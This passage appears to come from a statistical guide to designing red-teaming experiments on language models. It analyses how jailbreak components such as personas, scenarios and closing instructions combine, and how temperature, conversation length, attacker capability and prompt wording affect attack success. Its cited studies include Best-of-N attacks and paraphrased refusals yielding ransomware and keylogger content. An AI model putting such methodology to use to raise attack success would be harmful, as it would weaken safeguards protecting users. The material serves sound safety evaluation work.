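| Scenario–instructions interaction, no persona | +35.0 | 32.9 to 37.0 | −10.2 to 64.4 |
| Scenario–instructions interaction, with persona | −9.2 | −11.4 to −6.9 | −76.3 to 53.5 |

These figures also show what testing each part separately would have found. The scenario adds 38.4 points when the instructions are present, and the interaction is 35.0, so the scenario adds only 3.4 points to a plain request. By the same subtraction, the instructions alone add 18.7. A researcher who tested the two separately would expect the pair to add 22 points, but it adds 57.

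The interaction also appears when compliance is measured in odds, so the percentage scale doesn't explain it. Harmful compliance on plain requests averaged about 14%. From that baseline, the scenario multiplied the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.3 on its own and by about 5 when the instructions were present.

Adding a persona changes the interaction from 35.0 to −9.2 points. The three-way interaction is the difference, −9.2 − 35.0 = −44.2 points, which is larger in magnitude than either two-way interaction. Part of the reversal is probably a ceiling effect on one model, Qwen3-14B, which complied about 92% of the time when all three components were present. That left little room for a joint effect. Chowdhury and colleagues report averages without Qwen3-14B, in which the interaction with a persona is only about −4 points. The figure for Qwen3-14B must therefore be about −26 for the four-model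 average to reach −9.2.

The choice of outcome measure also matters. In the three-model results, two combinations had refusal rates of about 24%, within 0.1 percentage points of each other, but their rates of harmful compliance differed by 15 points. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have hidden this difference.

### Narrow intervals and wide bounds

The 95% intervals are only a few points wide, but they cover just one source of uncertainty, the choice of requests. The researchers drew new lists at random from their own requests, with repeats allowed, and recalculated every contrast 5,000 times. Each time they drew a request, they included all its responses, across every model, template and version. Each interval contains the middle 95% of the results for a contrast. Because only the requests were resampled, the intervals don't show how the results would change with a fifth template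 or another model.

The intervals also don't account for labelling errors. The dataset has 58,496 entries, one for each combination of request, version, template and model. The judges marked 9,302 of them as uncertain, including 8,001 they had labelled as harmful compliance. To calculate the bounds in the last column, the researchers allowed any uncertain label and any label in the "something else" group to change, and chose the changes that moved each contrast as far as possible in each direction. The bounds are widest for the interactions because an interaction combines four cells, while a simple comparison uses only two.

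Under these bounds, the two large additions stay positive, but either interaction could have the opposite sign. The worst case is unlikely, because the judges' mistakes could erase the +35.0 interaction only by overstating harmful compliance in some cells and understating it in others. Errors at the same rate in every cell would only shrink the interaction, to about 23 points if a third of the harmful labels were wrong. When the researchers let only the "something else" labels change, the interaction without a persona stayed between 11.4 and 51.8.

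There is good evidence that the scenario and the instructions reinforce each other when there is no persona. The −9.2 estimate is much less certain because it is small, depends heavily on one model, and changes sign even under the narrower bounds. Human labels would help more than additional requests.

### Testing half the cells

The number of cells doubles with each new component, so ten components need 1,024 cells. A fractional factorial design runs only a carefully chosen subset of them.

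For three components, a half fraction might use the four cells with a plus sign in the PSC column, which are P alone, S alone, C alone and all three together. In these four rows, the P column is identical to the SC column. Calculating the persona's main effect is therefore the same as calculating the interaction between scenario and instructions, and collecting more responses can't separate the two. Statisticians call these effects aliases. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the handbook of the US standards institute, describes this as a drawback of using the product of two columns to set a third.

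The invented rates show the cost.

| Main effect | All eight cells | P, S, C and all three | None and the three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 17.5 | 27.5 | 7.5 |
| Scenario | 30 | 32.5 | 27.5 |
| Closing instructions | 30 | 37.5 | 22.5 |

The persona seems to add 27.5 points in one half fraction and 7.5 in the other. Its true main effect is 17.5 points, so each estimate is off by 10 points, which is half of the 20-point interaction between the other two components. A team that tests each component alone and then all three together, but never the plain request, has run one of these half fractions, perhaps without realising it.

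In the role-play study, the interaction between scenario and instructions averages 12.9 points over the two persona settings. A half fraction would therefore have overstated or understated the persona's main effect by about 6.5 points, depending on which half the researchers ran.

Running fewer cells doesn't improve precision either. Chen compares a fraction with a full design that has the same total number of responses. In a half fraction, each cell has twice the weight in the estimate, which multiplies its contribution to the variance by four. But each cell also has twice as many responses, which halves that contribution, and there are half as many cells, so the total variance is unchanged (4 × ½ × ½ = 1). A fraction can have a slightly smaller true variance on average if the aliased effects vary between requests, but the usual standard error doesn't reflect this gain.

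Running a fraction of the cells therefore saves money only when each additional cell has its own cost, such as the cost of resetting a machine in a factory. In red teaming, a new cell usually means joining pieces of text in a different way, so a study of three or four components should run all the cells.

A team that has run half of a design can run the other half later to complete the full factorial, as NIST suggests. Choosing the analysis by first testing whether the aliased interactions are zero is riskier. Chen finds that this can produce confidence intervals that miss the true value too often.

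### Resolution

With more components, a fraction can use more distant aliases. A design's resolution describes how distant they are.

| Resolution | A main effect may be mixed with | A two-way interaction may be mixed with | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | two-way interactions | main effects | 3 components, 4 of 8 cells |
| IV | three-way interactions | other two-way interactions | 4 components, 8 of 16 cells |
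| V | four-way interactions | three-way interactions | 5 components, 16 of 32 cells |

*Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* (2024) recommends pairing effects that are probably important with effects that are probably negligible. Designers usually assume that interactions among many factors are small.

This assumption worked fairly well in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026), a study of training methods, not jailbreaks. Sengupta tested five changes to a small language model in 16 of the 32 possible combinations, training each combination twice with different random seeds, and measured the model's prediction error on new text. The best change reduced the error by 0.098 units on average, while the largest interaction was about 0.024 by the definition used here, so the gains mostly added up. Each combination required training a new model, so leaving out 16 of them saved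 money.

The study also illustrates the weakness of one-at-a-time tests. One change, a gate in the model's attention layers, reduced the error by 0.019 when Sengupta added it alone to the basic model, but its average effect over the 16 combinations was close to zero. The design can't show which of the other changes cancelled the benefit. It also can't separate any two-way interaction from the three-way interaction of the remaining changes, so a small estimate could combine two large effects with opposite signs.

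The role-play results include a three-way interaction of −44 points, so red-teaming studies can't safely assume that three-way interactions are negligible. A resolution V design with two more components would have mixed this interaction with a two-way interaction. For five components, it is safer to run all 32 cells, as An and colleagues did in their experiment on manipulative phrasing.

### Orthogonal arrays

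Fractional factorials belong to a larger family of designs called orthogonal arrays, which are tables with one row for each test and one column for each factor. An array has strength 2 if every pair of columns contains every combination of levels equally often, and strength 3 if the same holds for every three columns. For a regular two-level fraction, such as those above, the resolution is the strength plus one.

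Factors can have more than two levels. *Orthogonal Arrays* (Lin and Stufken, 2025) gives a nine-row array of strength 2 for four factors with three levels each. A red team could use it to combine three personas, three scenarios, three languages and three answer formats in nine tests instead of 81.

Orthogonal arrays work best when few factors matter. An array of strength 2 contains a complete factorial experiment for any two of its factors, so if researchers are right that only two factors affect the result, they don't need to know in advance which two.

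Some arrays spread the aliasing across many main effects. Lin and Stufken show one with 12 rows for 11 two-level factors. No main effect is identical to a two-way interaction, but each interaction has a correlation of one third, positive or negative, with the main effect of every factor outside it. If two components interact strongly, the interaction slightly distorts the estimates of the nine other main effects instead of making one unusable. Such an array can screen a long list of components efficiently, provided that the team retests the ones that appear effective in a full factorial.

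### Covering arrays

A covering array does not have to be balanced. Every combination of levels for any two factors must appear at least once, but some may appear more often. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (Tzanakis, 2017) gives the example of a payment system with four factors, such as the browser and the database, and three options for each. Ten tests cover every pair of options from different factors, while testing every full combination would take 81.

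Software engineers use these arrays to find failures. The approach depends on most failures being triggered by a combination of only a few factors, and there is strong evidence that this is true of ordinary software. Tzanakis cites a review of 15 years of medical device recalls, which found that testing all pairs of factors could have detected 97% of the defects, and testing all combinations of four could have detected all of them.

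Covering arrays are not designed to estimate effects. If a prompt with a certain persona, language and answer format succeeds, any of the three could be responsible, and the array may not contain another prompt that differs in only one of them. *TestifAI* (2026) makes the same point about tests of image and text models, where earlier work used covering arrays to diversify inputs and did not model how the factors interact.

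The method also assumes that one test is enough to reveal a faulty combination, which is usually true of ordinary programs but not of language models. If a model complies with a certain combination in 5% of its responses, one test will miss the problem 95% of the time. Teams that use covering arrays for red teaming should therefore send many requests, or sample many responses, for each row.

The guarantee also depends on how the team defines its factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) explains for questions about images. Suppose a team has 20 ways of altering the image and 20 ways of altering the text. If it treats these as two factors with 20 levels each, covering all pairs takes 400 tests. If it instead describes each alteration by one of four types and one of five strengths, it has four smaller factors, and 25 tests cover all pairs of their levels. The team can then report full two-way coverage even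 though most of the 400 original pairings are untested. *M³-Test* therefore scores a set of tests by the failures it exposes rather than by its coverage.

### Limiting how many components are active

In an ordinary two-level factorial, each component is present in half of the cells. With 15 components, the average prompt would contain seven or eight of them, and some would contain nearly all. Such prompts are long and confusing, and real attackers might never write them. *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) develops designs in which every prompt has the same small number of components. Each component appears about as often as any other, and each pair of components appears about as often as any other pair.

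One study tried the method on harmless prompts for school mathematics. Each prompt combined exactly three of 15 candidate instructions, such as asking the model to draw a table, which made 455 prompts possible. Each design tested only 21 of them. Llama 3.1 8B answered the same 200 problems under every prompt.

The researchers used each design's results to predict the three most helpful and the three most harmful instructions, then tested both predictions on new problems. The predictions of harm were mostly correct. For eight of the nine designs, the prompt predicted to be harmful lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points. The predictions of benefit were much weaker. The best design's helpful prompt raised accuracy by 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, so the gain could easily be chance. A design made of 21 randomly chosen prompts did almost as well. Its helpful prompt raised accuracy by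 1.1 points, and its harmful prompt lowered it by 6.7. The model already solved about 83% of the problems without any of the instructions, which made improvements hard to find. This one case does not show that the more careful designs predict better than a random one.

The design has two limits. First, each prompt with three components contains three pairs, so 21 prompts cover at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs. At least 42 pairs are never tested, and the experiment can't directly measure their interactions. Second, every prompt has the same number of components, so adding one means removing another. The results therefore show only how each component compares with the others. If all 15 helped equally, every prompt would improve by the same amount and the analysis would find no effects. A separate test of plain prompts is needed to show whether any component helps at all.

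In red teaming, designs of this kind are a reasonable way to shorten a long list of components. Because they measure interactions poorly, studying interactions requires a full factorial on the few components that remain.

### Parts that do not fit together

Some combinations make no sense, such as giving the model two personas or asking for both a one-word answer and a detailed report. If the options exclude each other, researchers can treat them as levels of one factor, such as a persona factor with the levels none, doctor and teacher. If only a few combinations are impossible, they can use a covering array that leaves these out. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) defines covering arrays in a way that allows for such constraints. In a factorial experiment, leaving out a combination makes at least one interaction impossible to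 estimate, and the researchers should say which.

Removing one part of an attack can also make another part less coherent. Chowdhury and colleagues kept the wording of each part fixed when they removed the others. This is necessary for a clean comparison, but closing instructions written to follow a scenario may sound odd without one. Some of the 35-point interaction may therefore come from less coherent prompts. The researchers could check this by writing a second set of instructions that reads equally well with and without a scenario.

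Each component also has several parts. The closing instructions, for example, contain a task, rules and a format for the answer, and the experiment measures only their joint effect. To measure their effects individually, the researchers would have to vary each part as a separate factor.

### Blocking and randomisation

Researchers can test the same harmful request in all eight versions, because each conversation with a model can start with no record of the others. The eight tests form a block, a group of tests that share the same starting conditions, and the researchers compare versions within it. In a factorial drug trial, by contrast, each patient can receive only one combination of drugs, so the researchers must assign combinations at random.

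A study should nearly always use the same requests in every cell, because this kind of blocking can make a comparison much more precise. In an invented example, an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 plain requests and on 50 of 100 requests with a framing added. If the two sets contain different requests, the standard error of the 10-point difference is about 7 points. If they contain the same requests, and the framing turns 12 failures into successes and two successes into failures, the standard error is about 3.6 points.

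Random order still matters. Suppose a team tests all the prompts with a persona on Monday and the rest on Tuesday, and the company updates the model overnight. The estimated effect of the persona then includes the effect of the update. The team can avoid this by running all eight versions of a request close together, in random order, and shuffling the responses before a judge sees them.

If the work has to be split into two batches, the team can use the half fractions again, running the four cells with a plus sign in the PSC column in one batch and the other four in the next. If the model's success rate drifts by 2 points between batches, equally in every cell, the main effects and two-way interactions stay correct, because each of their columns has two plus signs and two minus signs within each batch. Only the three-way interaction is affected, and it is wrong by 4 × 2 = 8 points. This split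 works well when the three-way interaction is of little interest. A team that suspects one as large as in the role-play study should keep all eight versions of each request in the same batch.

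## When is a response surface useful?

In the factorial experiments above, each part of an attack is either present or absent. Other factors, such as the sampling temperature, the length of the conversation, the number of attempts, or the gap in capability between attacker and target, vary by degree. A response surface is a formula, fitted to test results, that predicts the outcome for any combination of such settings, including untested ones.

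Statisticians first developed the method to find the best operating conditions in the chemical industry, as Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues explain in *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* (2006). In red teaming, it can help a developer predict how much riskier a model becomes at higher temperatures or in longer conversations.

### Why two levels cannot show a curve

Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of requests at a low temperature, 25% at a medium one and 10% at a high one. A team that tests only the low and high settings would conclude that temperature makes no difference, because two settings are too few to reveal a curve.

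Such bends occur in real data. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied both the attacker's resources and how much OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned before answering. On tasks with clear rules, such as arithmetic with a misleading instruction inserted, attacks succeeded less often as the models reasoned more. But in some settings, the success rate first rose with more reasoning and then fell, perhaps because a model needs a certain amount of computation to follow the attacker's instruction at all.

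### The second-order model

The usual response surface for two factors is

log-odds of success = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₁x₁² + b₂₂x₂² + b₁₂x₁x₂.

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two factors, coded so that −1 is a low setting, 0 is the middle setting and +1 is a high setting.

- The constant b₀ is the log-odds of success when both factors are at their middle settings.
- The linear coefficients b₁ and b₂ give the slope for each factor at that point.
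- The squared coefficients b₁₁ and b₂₂ give the curvature. If b₁₁ is negative, raising the first factor helps the attack less and less, and eventually hurts it.
- The cross coefficient b₁₂ is the interaction. It gives the change in one factor's slope when the other factor rises by one unit.

A straight line in log-odds is an S-shaped curve in percentages, so when a response surface is fitted in log-odds, its squared terms measure only the bending that this S-shape doesn't already produce.

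### Testing nine settings

A central composite design is a standard way to collect the data. With two factors, it has four corner points, which combine the low and high settings as in a two-level factorial. It also has four axial points, where one factor is set below its low setting or above its high setting while the other stays in the middle, and a centre point, which researchers usually test several times.

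The corners alone can't reveal curvature because a squared factor equals 1 at both −1 and +1. In those four cells, b₁₁ and b₂₂ only add a constant, which no analysis can separate from b₀. The centre point shows whether the surface bends, but gives only the sum of b₁₁ and b₂₂. The axial points show how much each factor contributes to the bending.

A team can therefore build the design in stages. The textbook *RSM Simplified* suggests first adding centre points to a two-level experiment, then completing the design only if they reveal curvature that matters.

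### From coefficients to success rates

In an invented example, x₁ is temperature, with a middle setting of 0.7 and steps of 0.5. The other factor, x₂, is conversation length, with a middle setting of 8 turns and steps of 5. (A turn is one user message and the model's reply.) The axial points lie 1.4 steps from the centre, about as far out as the corners. The fitted surface is

log-odds = −1.0 + 0.2x₁ + 0.6x₂ − 0.3x₁² − 0.2x₂² + 0.4x₁x₂.

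At a temperature of 1.2 and 13 turns, both factors equal +1. The log-odds are −1.0 + 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.4 = −0.3. The odds are e^(−0.3), or 0.741, which gives a success rate of 0.741/1.741 = 42.6%.

| Point | Temperature | Turns | Predicted rate | With b₁₂ set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.7 | 8 | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Corner | 0.2 | 3 | 13.0% | 9.1% |
| Corner | 1.2 | 3 | 9.1% | 13.0% |
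| Corner | 0.2 | 13 | 18.2% | 25.0% |
| Corner | 1.2 | 13 | 42.6% | 33.2% |
| Axial | 0 | 8 | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| Axial | 1.4 | 8 | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| Axial | 0.7 | 1 | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Axial | 0.7 | 15 | 36.5% | 36.5% |

The cross term makes the effect of temperature depend on the length of the conversation. Increasing the temperature from 0.2 to 1.2 lowers the success rate from 13.0% to 9.1% at 3 turns, but raises it from 18.2% to 42.6% at 13 turns. Without the cross term, the same increase would multiply the odds of success by about 1.5 at either length. A developer who tested only short conversations would wrongly conclude that a higher temperature is slightly safer.

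Contour lines on a plot of temperature against turns join settings with equal predicted rates. Without the cross term, these lines are parts of ellipses aligned with the axes. The cross term tilts the ellipses, so the predicted rate falls slowly along one diagonal and steeply along the other.

The formula also predicts the rate between the tested points. For a temperature of 1.0 and 10 turns, x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.4, so the predicted rate is 33.5%.

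### The best design depends on the answer

Khuri and colleagues point out that classical response-surface designs assume a continuous outcome with the same variance at every setting. Yes-or-no outcomes don't fit these assumptions. The information from one response about the log-odds is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%, so a setting with a 1% success rate needs about 25 times as many responses as one with a 50% rate for the same precision.

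The most informative settings are therefore those with middling success rates, but researchers don't know which settings these are until they fit the surface. Khuri and colleagues review several ways to handle this, including starting from a best guess of the coefficients and updating the design in stages. For most red teams, a small pilot at all nine settings should be enough to show which need more responses.

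### When the formula has the wrong shape

A lack-of-fit test compares the fitted surface with a model that gives each setting its own success rate. With nine settings, there are nine rates to compare with the second-order formula's six coefficients, so the test has three degrees of freedom. If the separate rates fit the data much better than chance would explain, the formula has the wrong shape.

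In a factory, repeated runs at the centre show how much the outcome varies when the settings stay the same, and the test uses this variation as its baseline. In red teaming, researchers can already roughly estimate the sampling error from the number of responses. Repeating the centre point at the start, middle and end of a study is still useful because it can reveal changes in the model or the judge.

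The test can miss a sudden change between two tested settings. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) reports such a change outside red teaming, in a language model that controlled a simulated distillation process. Without reasoning, its control error was close to zero at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, jumped at 0.8, and became unstable at 1.0. With reasoning on, the error at 1.0 was near zero. A quadratic curve can't stay flat and then jump, so it would spread the rise over a wide range of temperatures and might make the safe settings look risky.

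When researchers expect a flat stretch followed by a steep one, a spline is a better choice. It joins several short curves end to end, and each can have its own slope. A Gaussian process is more flexible still. It assumes that nearby settings have similar outcomes, and estimates from the data how quickly this similarity fades with distance. Its uncertainty grows far from the tested settings, so researchers can see where its predictions are less reliable. Both methods need more settings than a central composite design provides, and neither can locate a jump precisely unless researchers test on both sides of it.

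### Predicting beyond the tested range

Even a surface that fits well can give implausible predictions outside the tested range. In the invented example, the longest tested conversation has 15 turns. For 30 turns at a temperature of 0.7, the formula predicts a success rate of 9.7%, the same as for a single turn. The negative squared term must eventually bring the curve down, but no observation supports this decline.

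Formulas based on a mechanism can extrapolate better. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, fitted a surface to a version of the Best-of-N attack that samples several responses to each altered request. The model assumes that one response succeeds with probability

p = e^(−α − η/T),

where T is the temperature. The barrier α depends only on the request, while η also depends on the alteration. Five parameters describe how the barriers vary, and these determine the success rate for any number of alterations and responses per alteration.

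Biroli fitted the surface to results with up to 100 alterations per request and used it to predict results with 10,000. On two Qwen2.5 models, its predictions of the share of requests that never succeeded were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 2 for the simpler Beta distribution model. On the smaller Qwen2.5 model, the surface and the Beta model were equally accurate up to about 300 alterations, so the data used for fitting could not have shown which would predict better at 10,000.

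The list of requests also limits extrapolation. The Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* describes cases in which the chance that every sample fails eventually falls exponentially with the number of samples. Biroli argues that a finite list of requests can produce such a fall. Once the attack has broken almost every request, the rest of the curve describes only the hardest one. In Biroli's data, the exponential fall began later when the list was longer, which supports this explanation.

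The fitted levels are less trustworthy than the shape of the curve. On the smaller model, a human check confirmed only 14% of the responses the main judge marked as harmful. The predictions held about as well under a stricter judge, though the parameter values were different.

### The gap between attacker and target

No published red-teaming study appears to use a central composite design or the similar Box–Behnken design. Elsewhere in machine learning, *Optimization of Actuarial Neural Networks with Response Surface Methodology* (2024) uses a central composite design to choose neural-network settings. These designs may be absent from red teaming partly because, as with fractional factorials, testing fewer settings saves little when the work is automated. With 1,800 responses, a team could collect 200 at each of nine settings or 72 at each point of a five-by-five grid, and the grid is more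 likely to reveal a sudden change.

The nearest real case is *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), which studies how attack success depends on the capabilities of the attacker and the target. The February 2026 revision covers more than 600 attacker–target pairs. The details below come from the first version, dated May 2025 and titled *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, which covers more than 500 pairs among 27 models.

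Each attacker was a language model that the researchers had fine-tuned to stop it refusing. It ran two automated attacks that imitate human testers, on 50 requests from HarmBench, with up to 25 attempts per request. The researchers kept the higher of the two success rates. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and defined the gap as

gap = log-odds of the attacker's score − log-odds of the target's score.

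If the attacker scores 60% and the target 80%, the gap is 0.41 − 1.39 = −0.98. For each target, the researchers then fitted a straight line,

log-odds of success = a + b × gap,

which becomes an S-shaped curve in percentages. Success falls steeply once the target is more capable than the attacker.

Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve to the Qwen2.5 models, and it closely matched results on the most capable closed reasoning models, which they had kept out of the fit. Those targets were all more capable than every attacker, so the comparison tested only the lower part of the curve. In a related analysis that excluded outliers, the target's capability explained 80% of the variation in the highest success rate any attacker achieved against it.

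The outliers were early Llama models, which resisted even much more capable attackers. The curve for the Llama 3 family was also shifted from the others, because attackers needed a larger capability advantage to reach the same success rate. Safety training therefore affects attack success separately from general capability, and the capability gap doesn't measure it.

The individual lines also can't show that the gap is the right variable. Each target's score is constant, so a line in the gap for that target is equivalent to a line in the attacker's capability. A fuller test would fit one second-order model to all the targets, with the attacker's and target's capabilities as separate factors. The gap model is the special case in which their linear coefficients are equal and opposite, and the squared and cross terms are zero. A lack-of-fit test could check these restrictions. The fitted curves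 also leave out the kind of harm, the temperature and the number of attempts, so they can't show whether any of these changes the effect of the gap.

The paper's forecast for human red-teamers goes further beyond the data. It assigns human attackers an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, although the strongest attacking model scored about 62%, and predicts that people will become less effective as models improve. The formula gives the same prediction for a human attacking a model that scores 95.9% as for a model that scores 60% attacking one that scores 80%, because the gap in log-odds is the same. People may have skills in persuasion or deception that the exam doesn't measure, and no humans took part in the experiment, so it didn't test whether the score gap is enough to predict their success.

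## How much does the wording of a prompt change the result?

Wording has no numeric scale, so researchers can't fit a curve between the tested prompts as they can between tested temperatures or conversation lengths. A single role-play framing can be worded in thousands of ways, and most studies test only one or a few. If those wordings have different success rates, the result depends partly on which ones the researchers happened to write.

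### Three sources of variation

Researchers use "prompt sensitivity" for three different things:

- Sampling variation is the difference between responses to exactly the same prompt.
- Wording variation is the difference between paraphrases of one framing.
- A framing effect is the difference between two framings, such as a story and a stated purpose, averaged over the ways of wording each.

Repeating a prompt is enough to measure sampling variation. In *The Instability of Safety*, the verdict on a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the verdict from a larger set of responses 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. The study recommends one response per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Much of the instability came from ambiguous requests. Verdicts were unstable for 89% of the copyright requests and for none of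 the 15 about self-harm.

Repetition doesn't help with the other two sources. Suppose a team writes one story prompt and one stated-purpose prompt and sends each of them 10,000 times. The gap between the two success rates is

observed gap = framing effect + difference due to wording + sampling error.

With so many responses, the sampling error is close to zero, but the team has still measured only the combined effect of framing and wording. The story prompt may have done better because stories work better or because this story was well written. The two effects are aliased, as effects are in a half-fraction factorial design.

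### Clark's argument

Psychologists had the same problem with words, which Herbert Clark called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells his main example, which he took from an earlier paper by Coleman. Suppose people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people and finds that they spell the nouns better. Another picks different words and finds the opposite. Both results can be statistically significant, and both would probably hold up with new participants, because each is true of the words that the experimenter chose, though not of nouns and verbs in general.

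Clark concluded that a result from a few items extends to all such items only if the analysis treats the items, like the participants, as a sample. Mitterer (2022), in *A "names-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in studies of name-based racial discrimination*, applies this to an experiment that emailed more than 250,000 people to compare how often they answered senders with names associated with Black or White people. The experiment used only 10 names, so its evidence about names in general was much weaker than the number of recipients suggests.

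Ignoring variation between items can produce many false findings. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect. In extreme cases, tests that ignored one source of variation produced false positives at least ten times as often as they should have.

Language models can respond very differently to wordings that people would consider equivalent. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count how often a word appeared in a list of 15 items. It was right 61.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 88.6% of the time when the list came first. Each figure comes from 500 trials, so the usual margin of error is about 4 points or less. That margin covers only the choice of lists, so it greatly understates the uncertainty about GPT-4's ability to count.

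Clark's argument applies only to studies whose conclusions extend beyond the prompts tested. If a developer wants to know whether an update blocks one particular jailbreak that is circulating online, the argument doesn't apply, because that prompt is the whole population of interest. It does apply once the developer claims that the update blocks role-play jailbreaks in general.

### Separating wording from framing

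Several paraphrases of each framing are enough to separate the effect of the framing from the effect of its wording. Suppose a team writes five story prompts and five stated-purpose prompts, and applies each to the same 400 requests, with one response per request.

| Framing | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 22% | 35% | 28% | 41% | 24% | 30% |
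| Stated purpose | 30% | 18% | 37% | 26% | 14% | 25% |

A team that had written only the first prompt in each row would have found the stated-purpose prompt 8 points ahead of the story prompt. The stated-purpose prompt comes out ahead in nine of the 25 possible pairings of one story prompt with one stated-purpose prompt.

Every prompt in a row has the same framing, so framing can't explain the spread within a row. The variance is 62.5 in the first row and 85 in the second, or about 74 on average. With 400 requests per prompt, sampling variation accounts for at most 5 of that 74. The remaining 69 comes from wording, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 points.

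If the team ignores wording and pools its 2,000 responses per framing, the 5-point gap between the averages has a standard error of 1.4 points and looks convincing. If it treats the five wordings as a sample, the standard error is √(74/5 + 74/5) = 5.4 points, and the gap could easily be chance. Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. These five story prompts did beat these five stated-purpose prompts on these requests. The data don't show that stories beat stated purposes. (In larger designs, random effects in a mixed model do the same job.)

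If the team also rewords the base requests, it should use the same reworded requests in every framing. It can't match the wording of the framings themselves this way, because a story and a stated purpose have no words in common.

### Four system prompts

A system prompt is the standing instruction a developer gives a model before the user's first message. Weidener and colleagues ran all of *RefusalBench* with one short, neutral system prompt. To check whether that choice mattered, they sent 36 of their 141 protein-design prompts to five models under four alternative system prompts, with five responses each. The table shows the share of responses that were refusals.

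| Model | No system prompt | Model cast as a careful researcher | User described as an approved researcher | Told to refuse when in doubt | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% | 5.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% | 6.7 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.6% | 35.6 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% | 26.7 points |
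| Amazon Nova Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.7% | 86.7 points |

The Anthropic models look far more stable than the others partly because both refused every borderline and dual-use prompt under all four system prompts. Their refusal rates could vary only on the benign prompts, which made up a third of the test. Sonnet's rate on those prompts ranged from 41.7% to 61.7%, a 20-point spread that shrinks to 6.7 points when averaged with the two groups it always refused. Most of the Anthropic refusals also came from a content filter in the company's interface, so some of the stability may come from the filter rather than the model.

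Nearly all the change in results for Mistral Large 3 and Nova Pro came from the one system prompt that told the model to refuse, an instruction that models are supposed to follow. The four system prompts give different instructions, and each has only one wording, so the test measures the effect of changing the instructions and provides little evidence about the effect of paraphrasing them.

Opus 4.7 came first with every prompt wording, which supports Weidener and colleagues' conclusion that the ranking of providers held. But the order below it changed with an instruction to refuse if in doubt, which moved Nova Pro from joint last to second, ahead of Sonnet 4.6.

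The result for DeepSeek R1 also depended on how the researchers handled a faulty judge, which labelled many long, substantive answers as non-responsive. When they counted those labels as refusals, R1 refused 93.3% of the time with no system prompt and 77.2% when told to refuse if in doubt, so the instruction seemed to make it less cautious. Without those labels, the rates were 15.0% and 31.1%.

### Altering prompts that a model refused

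In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) took about 65 cybersecurity requests that GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 had refused and made 25 altered versions of each. People then coded the responses. GPT-4o gave at least some of the forbidden content in 4.37% of its responses and GPT-4.1 in 5.28%. At least one of the 25 versions succeeded for 27.7% of the requests to GPT-4o and 31.8% of those to GPT-4.1.

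Heverin describes about a third of the requests as locally unstable, but the flips were concentrated. If every request to GPT-4o had the same 4.37% chance of flipping on each of 25 alterations, 67% (1 − 0.9563²⁵) would have flipped at least once. Only 18 of the 65 did, averaging about four flips each.

What the request asked for mattered more than the type of alteration.

| Requested output | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
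|---|---|---|
| Ransomware text, such as a ransom note | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| Keylogger code | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| Other or mixed | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| Malware code | 0% | 0% |

The five types of alteration had a detectable but small effect. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.08 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-4.1.

Many of the alterations did more than paraphrase the prompt. Some added a framing by giving the model a role, and others changed the request by asking for a less detailed or more abstract answer. A model that refuses to write a working program but agrees to describe one in general terms may not be inconsistent. Sampling variation could also explain some of the changes from refusal to compliance. Every response in the analysis was to an altered prompt, so the data don't show how often the original would have succeeded in 25 tries. If a request succeeds 16% of the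 time, a single test will still produce a refusal 84% of the time.

The models are also old. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-4.1 in April 2025, so the flip rates are a poor guide to current models. The finding that flips are concentrated in a few requests is more likely to hold for current models.

### Evidence that wording matters less

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, found that paraphrasing the prompt affected refusals least of the four factors they varied. They gave 16 open-weight models harmless classification tasks, such as rating how offensive a text is, and counted how often the models refused. In each prompt, they asked how a person of a certain race, gender, religion or disability status would answer. The choice of model had the largest effect, followed by the task and then the persona.

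The nine paraphrases combined three phrasings with three answer formats, which ranged from a free answer to a forced choice. Format strongly affected how often some models refused. On the offensiveness task, Qwen1.5 32B refused 52% of prompts that allowed a free answer but only 17% across all three formats. If each format made up a third of the prompts, it refused almost none in the other two. By the same calculation, Gemma 2 9B also refused almost none in those two formats, while Llama 2 13B refused about 94%, compared with 74% of free-answer prompts.

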